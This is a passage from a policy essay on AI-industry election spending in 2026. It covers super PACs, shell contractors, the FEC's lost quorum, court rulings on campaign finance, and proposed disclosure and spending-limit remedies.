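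Companies would keep some influence even then. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position because officials depend on companies to invest and hire. OpenAI used this kind of pressure in 2024 when it warned that SB 1047 could drive talent out of California. After the 2026 midterms, technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to Smith. A governor whose state relies on taxes from technology workers would worry about such a loss even without being lobbied.

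Without industry money, the laws would most likely have differed in their details, with some states passing tougher duties and penalties. Voters would still have known little about the laws, the parties would still have looked alike on frontier safety, and most people would still have voted on the cost of living. The money worsens an existing weakness in accountability, but there is much less evidence that it created that weakness.

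### The industry's reply

Leading the Future's defenders can answer that its spending is political speech, which the Supreme Court protects, and that campaign advertising informs voters. They don't need to show that most people agree with them, because people with minority views have the same right to speak. Public First relies on that right too.

The claim about information has some support in research. John Coleman and Paul Manna (2000) studied the 1994 and 1996 House elections and found that candidates' campaign spending increased what people knew about the candidates. Voters can also reject the message, as they did in South Carolina when they voted against Darline Graham.

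The legal argument doesn't settle whether the spending helps voters judge officials. The First Amendment protects advertisements about immigration, like those run against Bores, even if their sponsor cares only about AI.

Some of the industry's spending fits its defence better. Build American AI campaigned on a real policy question, whether federal rules should replace state ones, and people who heard its case could agree or object. Leading the Future could have made the same argument against Bores by telling Manhattan voters that he had written a state AI safety law, explaining why it thought Congress should override such laws, and asking them to vote for someone else for that reason.

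## Proposed remedies: disclosure, limits on spending and company rules

Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules, stricter separation between candidates and the groups that spend to elect them, and an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires. Disclosure rules are the easiest of these to defend in court, because the judges who removed the limits on spending upheld the requirement to report it. But for most of the 2026 campaign, the FEC had too few members to enforce even the existing disclosure rules.

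### The two Delaware companies

By late October 2026, Leading the Future's party arms had paid $38.7 million to two little-known Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's figures, as summarised by Bot Mutiny. American Mission, the Republican arm, paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big, the Democratic arm, paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants.

Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), sent to the FEC on May 5, alleges that these payments hide who really received the money. Both companies were formed on October 30, 2025, use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and have no website. Their only known clients are Leading the Future's own committees, which reported buying polling, television advertising, text messages and much else from them.

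Federal law requires a super PAC to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but the super PAC usually doesn't have to name the subcontractors those suppliers pay. If Think Big pays an established advertising agency $1 million and the agency pays a film crew $100,000, Think Big names only the agency. The FEC approved this practice in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. It noted that the campaign's media firm was a separate business, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients.

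Campaign Legal Center argues that the Delaware companies fail all three tests. It also cites a 2002 settlement with Louis Jenkins, a former Senate candidate. Jenkins admitted routing payments through his media firm to hide his campaign's use of a phone bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, but it had earlier told WIRED that its tactics were legal. That position is arguable, because in 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. They reasoned that a committee must name the final recipient only if the company in between is merely a conduit. Lantern might not count as a conduit if its staff chose and supervised the pollsters and film crews. The public record doesn't show whether Lantern has any staff, so the FEC would have to investigate.

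A ruling against the super PACs would reveal their contractors; voters can already look up their donors. Naming the contractors could still hurt the network. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that contractors may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation, or for a network that helps both parties. A Democratic consultant could lose clients if that work became public. The names would also help the FEC check for illegal coordination, which can happen when a super PAC and a candidate share a consultant.

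Even specialists can misread the filings that are public. The complaint puts the network's funding at more than $125 million, including $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from each of the firm's two founders. FEC rules attribute a partnership's gift to its partners as well as to the firm, so the founders' combined $50 million is probably the same money as the firm's. Counting it once gives about $75 million, which matches the total in other accounts. The double count may also explain why Koltai cited FEC filings for the $125 million figure.

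### An agency that could not act

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It has lacked that number since May 1, 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Its staff kept publishing campaign reports, and the Justice Department could still prosecute crimes, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But nobody could act on a civil complaint like Campaign Legal Center's.

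This may soon change. The Senate was due to vote on December 7, 2026, on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would join the two remaining Democrats. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that they would inherit more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. With only four commissioners, every enforcement decision would have to be unanimous, so any one commissioner could block a case.

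The complaint against Leading the Future's arms isn't close to that deadline, because American Mission began its election spending in December 2025. But Campaign Legal Center argued that voters needed the contractors' names before the 2026 election, and voters didn't get them. The donors may treat any eventual FEC fine as a cost of campaigning.

### Naming donors before the vote

In its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, Issue One, a reform group that works with both parties, asks Congress to make political advertisers disclose their donors before election day. Super PACs can currently time their fundraising so that voters learn who paid only after they have voted, and dark money groups may never have to disclose their donors. The proposed requirement would close both gaps.

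A donor disclosure law covering both groups would reveal more about Public First's election money than about Leading the Future's. Leading the Future's super PACs already name their donors, but Public First's super PACs received $24.3 million from a nonprofit that does not name its own. The law would reveal the donors to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, only if it also covered advertisements about policy.

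Senate Republicans blocked bills of this kind, known as the DISCLOSE Act, in 2010, 2012 and 2022. Opponents argue that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. The Supreme Court shared that concern in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. It has been much more willing to accept disclosure for election advertising, so the main obstacle is the Senate, where Democrats will have a majority in January but not 60 votes.

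### Coordination rules after *NRSC v. FEC*

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court made stricter coordination rules harder to justify when it struck down limits on how much a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the 6–3 majority opinion in *NRSC v. FEC*, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*. The limits for a national party had ranged up to about $4.1 million for a Senate candidate and $130,600 for a House candidate.

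The Court had upheld these limits in 2001, partly to stop donors from gaining undue influence over officeholders. It has now rejected that reason for restricting political money. Restrictions must instead aim to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. The majority thought that limits on gifts to candidates, rules against passing gifts through a party, and disclosure were enough to prevent such exchanges. The FEC, which enforces those rules, had been unable to penalise anyone for 14 months when the Court ruled.

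The Supreme Court's decision in NRSC v. FEC gives the largest AI donors little new. It leaves the limits on gifts to parties in place, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). In 2026 an individual could give $44,300 a year to a national party committee's general account, so Marc Andreessen could not have moved his $25 million from Leading the Future to the Republican Party. In *NRSC v. FEC*, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expect parties to attract donors more than before, but super PACs to remain popular.

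Super PACs are still barred from coordinating with candidates, and Congress or the FEC could tighten the definition of coordination. A tighter definition would cover super PACs that plan their advertising with the candidates they support. It would not affect spending meant to deter lawmakers from backing AI safety laws, because that requires no contact with any candidate.

### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

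In November 2024, Maine voters approved a cap of $5,000 a year on gifts to any political committee for independent expenditures in state and local races. Nearly 75 percent voted for it, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Dinner Table Action v. Schneider* (2025), two committees and their founder sued, and a federal judge permanently blocked the law on July 15, 2025, ruling that *Citizens United* forbids such caps.

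Equal Citizens (2025), an advocacy group defending Maine's law, notes that the Supreme Court has consistently allowed limits on contributions, even while removing limits on spending. Suppose an investor offers $5 million to the super PAC supporting a state senator if she removes an audit requirement from a bill. The super PAC's advertising could be completely independent of her campaign, yet the investor would still have bought an official act. The law's defenders say a cap on contributions can prevent that exchange. The appeals court in *SpeechNow* rejected the idea that such contributions can corrupt, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

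The case is now before the federal appeals court in Boston. Campaign Legal Center, which is helping to defend the law, lists it as active. The Chamber has asked the court to strike down the cap as a violation of free speech. The Chamber's lawyers included Andrew Woodson of the firm Wiley Rein, apparently the man Trump nominated to the FEC.

A cap like Maine's would matter most to Meta, which put $65 million into super PACs for state elections. If every state had such a cap, Meta could give each of its four super PACs only $5,000 a year. But *Citizens United* would still let the company buy $65 million of advertising itself. Voters would then see Meta's name on the advertisements instead of a super PAC name like "Making Our Tomorrow", which would be an improvement even if total spending stayed the same.

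### Redefining corporate powers in Montana and Hawaii

Reformers in Montana and Hawaii have tried to get around *Citizens United* by changing corporate law. States create corporations and decide what powers to give them, so the reformers argue that a state can withhold the power to spend money on elections. Montana has reason to try a new approach because the Supreme Court struck down its century-old ban on corporate election spending in 2012.

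*Citizens United* itself is a serious obstacle to this argument. The majority wrote that a state may not make companies give up free speech in return for the advantages of incorporation. Reformers answer that a company can't lose a right to use a power it never had, but judges may well see this as the old ban in different words.

Even if courts accepted it, this remedy would miss many of the largest AI donors. It could stop Meta's gifts, but Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman and Dario Amodei could still give their own money. It might also stop Public First Action from funding super PACs if a state applied the rule to nonprofit corporations.

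### Voluntary rules for companies and candidates

Companies can limit their political spending without waiting for a court or Congress, as Anthropic did when it barred Public First Action from using its gifts for elections. A similar policy at Meta would remove far more election money, but outside shareholders can't force the company to adopt one because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which may let investors ask them for such policies.

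A ban on company donations would not have stopped OpenAI's Greg Brockman from funding Leading the Future, since he gave his own money. The super PAC's spokesman said no part of its network had ever received OpenAI funding, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI said its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the super PAC was set up but had no current role.

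An effective policy would therefore have to cover executives' own gifts and advice. OpenAI could ask its executives to publish their gifts to groups that lobby or campaign on AI. Banning the gifts would be harder to defend legally, because California law doesn't let employers stop employees from taking part in politics. Staff objections don't raise this legal problem, and they helped persuade Brockman to stop giving.

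Candidates can refuse direct contributions from AI executives but not independent expenditures. In 2012, Massachusetts Senate candidates Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown partly solved this problem by agreeing that if an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate would give half the cost of the advertising to a charity of the opponent's choice. Outside groups mostly stayed off television in that race.

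Such a pledge needs both candidates' consent, and the candidate who expects more outside help has little reason to agree. Alex Bores would have given up about $19 million in support to avoid $8 million in attacks. Public opinion may make refusing such help more attractive. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns against such candidates, commissioned the poll. Many voters also never learn who paid for an advertisement.

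### Free speech and the effect on safety groups

The free speech objection to spending limits is that reaching millions of people costs money, so limiting money limits speech. Limits on pooled money can also protect well-known candidates from lesser-known ones, and they constrain billionaires, who can spend alone, less than people who need to combine their money. If a federal law had capped gifts to super PACs at $5,000, neither AI network could have spent much on Bores's race. But Michael Bloomberg, whose super PAC spent $10 million supporting Bores's opponent, could have bought the same advertising in his own name.

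A cap would also limit the groups that want stronger AI laws. The table shows how each remedy would apply to the money that the main networks and Meta raised for 2025 and 2026, assuming it covered both federal and state elections.

| Remedy | Leading the Future | Meta | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the contractors behind shell companies | Reveals who received up to $38.7 million | No known effect | No known effect |
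| Name donors to nonprofits that fund super PACs | Little effect on its super PACs | None, because Meta gives directly | Reveals who gave $24.3 million |
| Cap gifts to each super PAC at $5,000 a year | Removes nearly all its super PAC money | Removes nearly all its super PAC money | Removes nearly all its super PAC money |
| End companies' power to spend on elections | Donors could give personally | Stops the $65 million | Could stop the nonprofit's transfers |
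| Company bans on election gifts | Could stop up to $50 million given through Andreessen Horowitz, but its founders could give personally instead | Stops the $65 million | None on Anthropic, which already has one for these gifts |

Safety groups could reasonably accept a cap on election spending that applied to everyone, since their side has more public support and would rely less on advertising. The risk is that companies would keep their lobbyists, and lobbying budgets would matter more if neither side could spend much on elections. Meta and Google have larger lobbying budgets than Anthropic.

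### Lobbying over bill text

None of the remedies in the table would affect lobbying over the wording of bills, which probably weakened the state AI safety laws more than election spending did. If Maine's cap had applied in California in 2025, a company could still have asked lawmakers to remove the audits from SB 53. Lobbying is hard to limit because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. But the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for lobbying in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), so legislators could require more disclosure.

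Colorado requires lobbyists to report whether they support, oppose, want to amend or are only monitoring a bill. If Congress adopted the same rule and required companies to report their spending on each bill, voters could see how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each spent on preemption and which side they took. Companies could also voluntarily publish their letters and suggested edits. Anthropic's role in weakening SB 1047 is well documented because its letter to Scott Wiener became public. Under a voluntary rule, however, a company can publish the requests that make it look responsible and make the others by phone.

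Legislatures could reduce that problem by keeping their own records. California could end the exemption that let officials withhold Wiener's correspondence with companies, and committees could publish the source of each amendment they adopt. New York could require its governor to publish proposed chapter amendments as soon as the sponsors receive them. That would have given New Yorkers ten days to read Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act and object.
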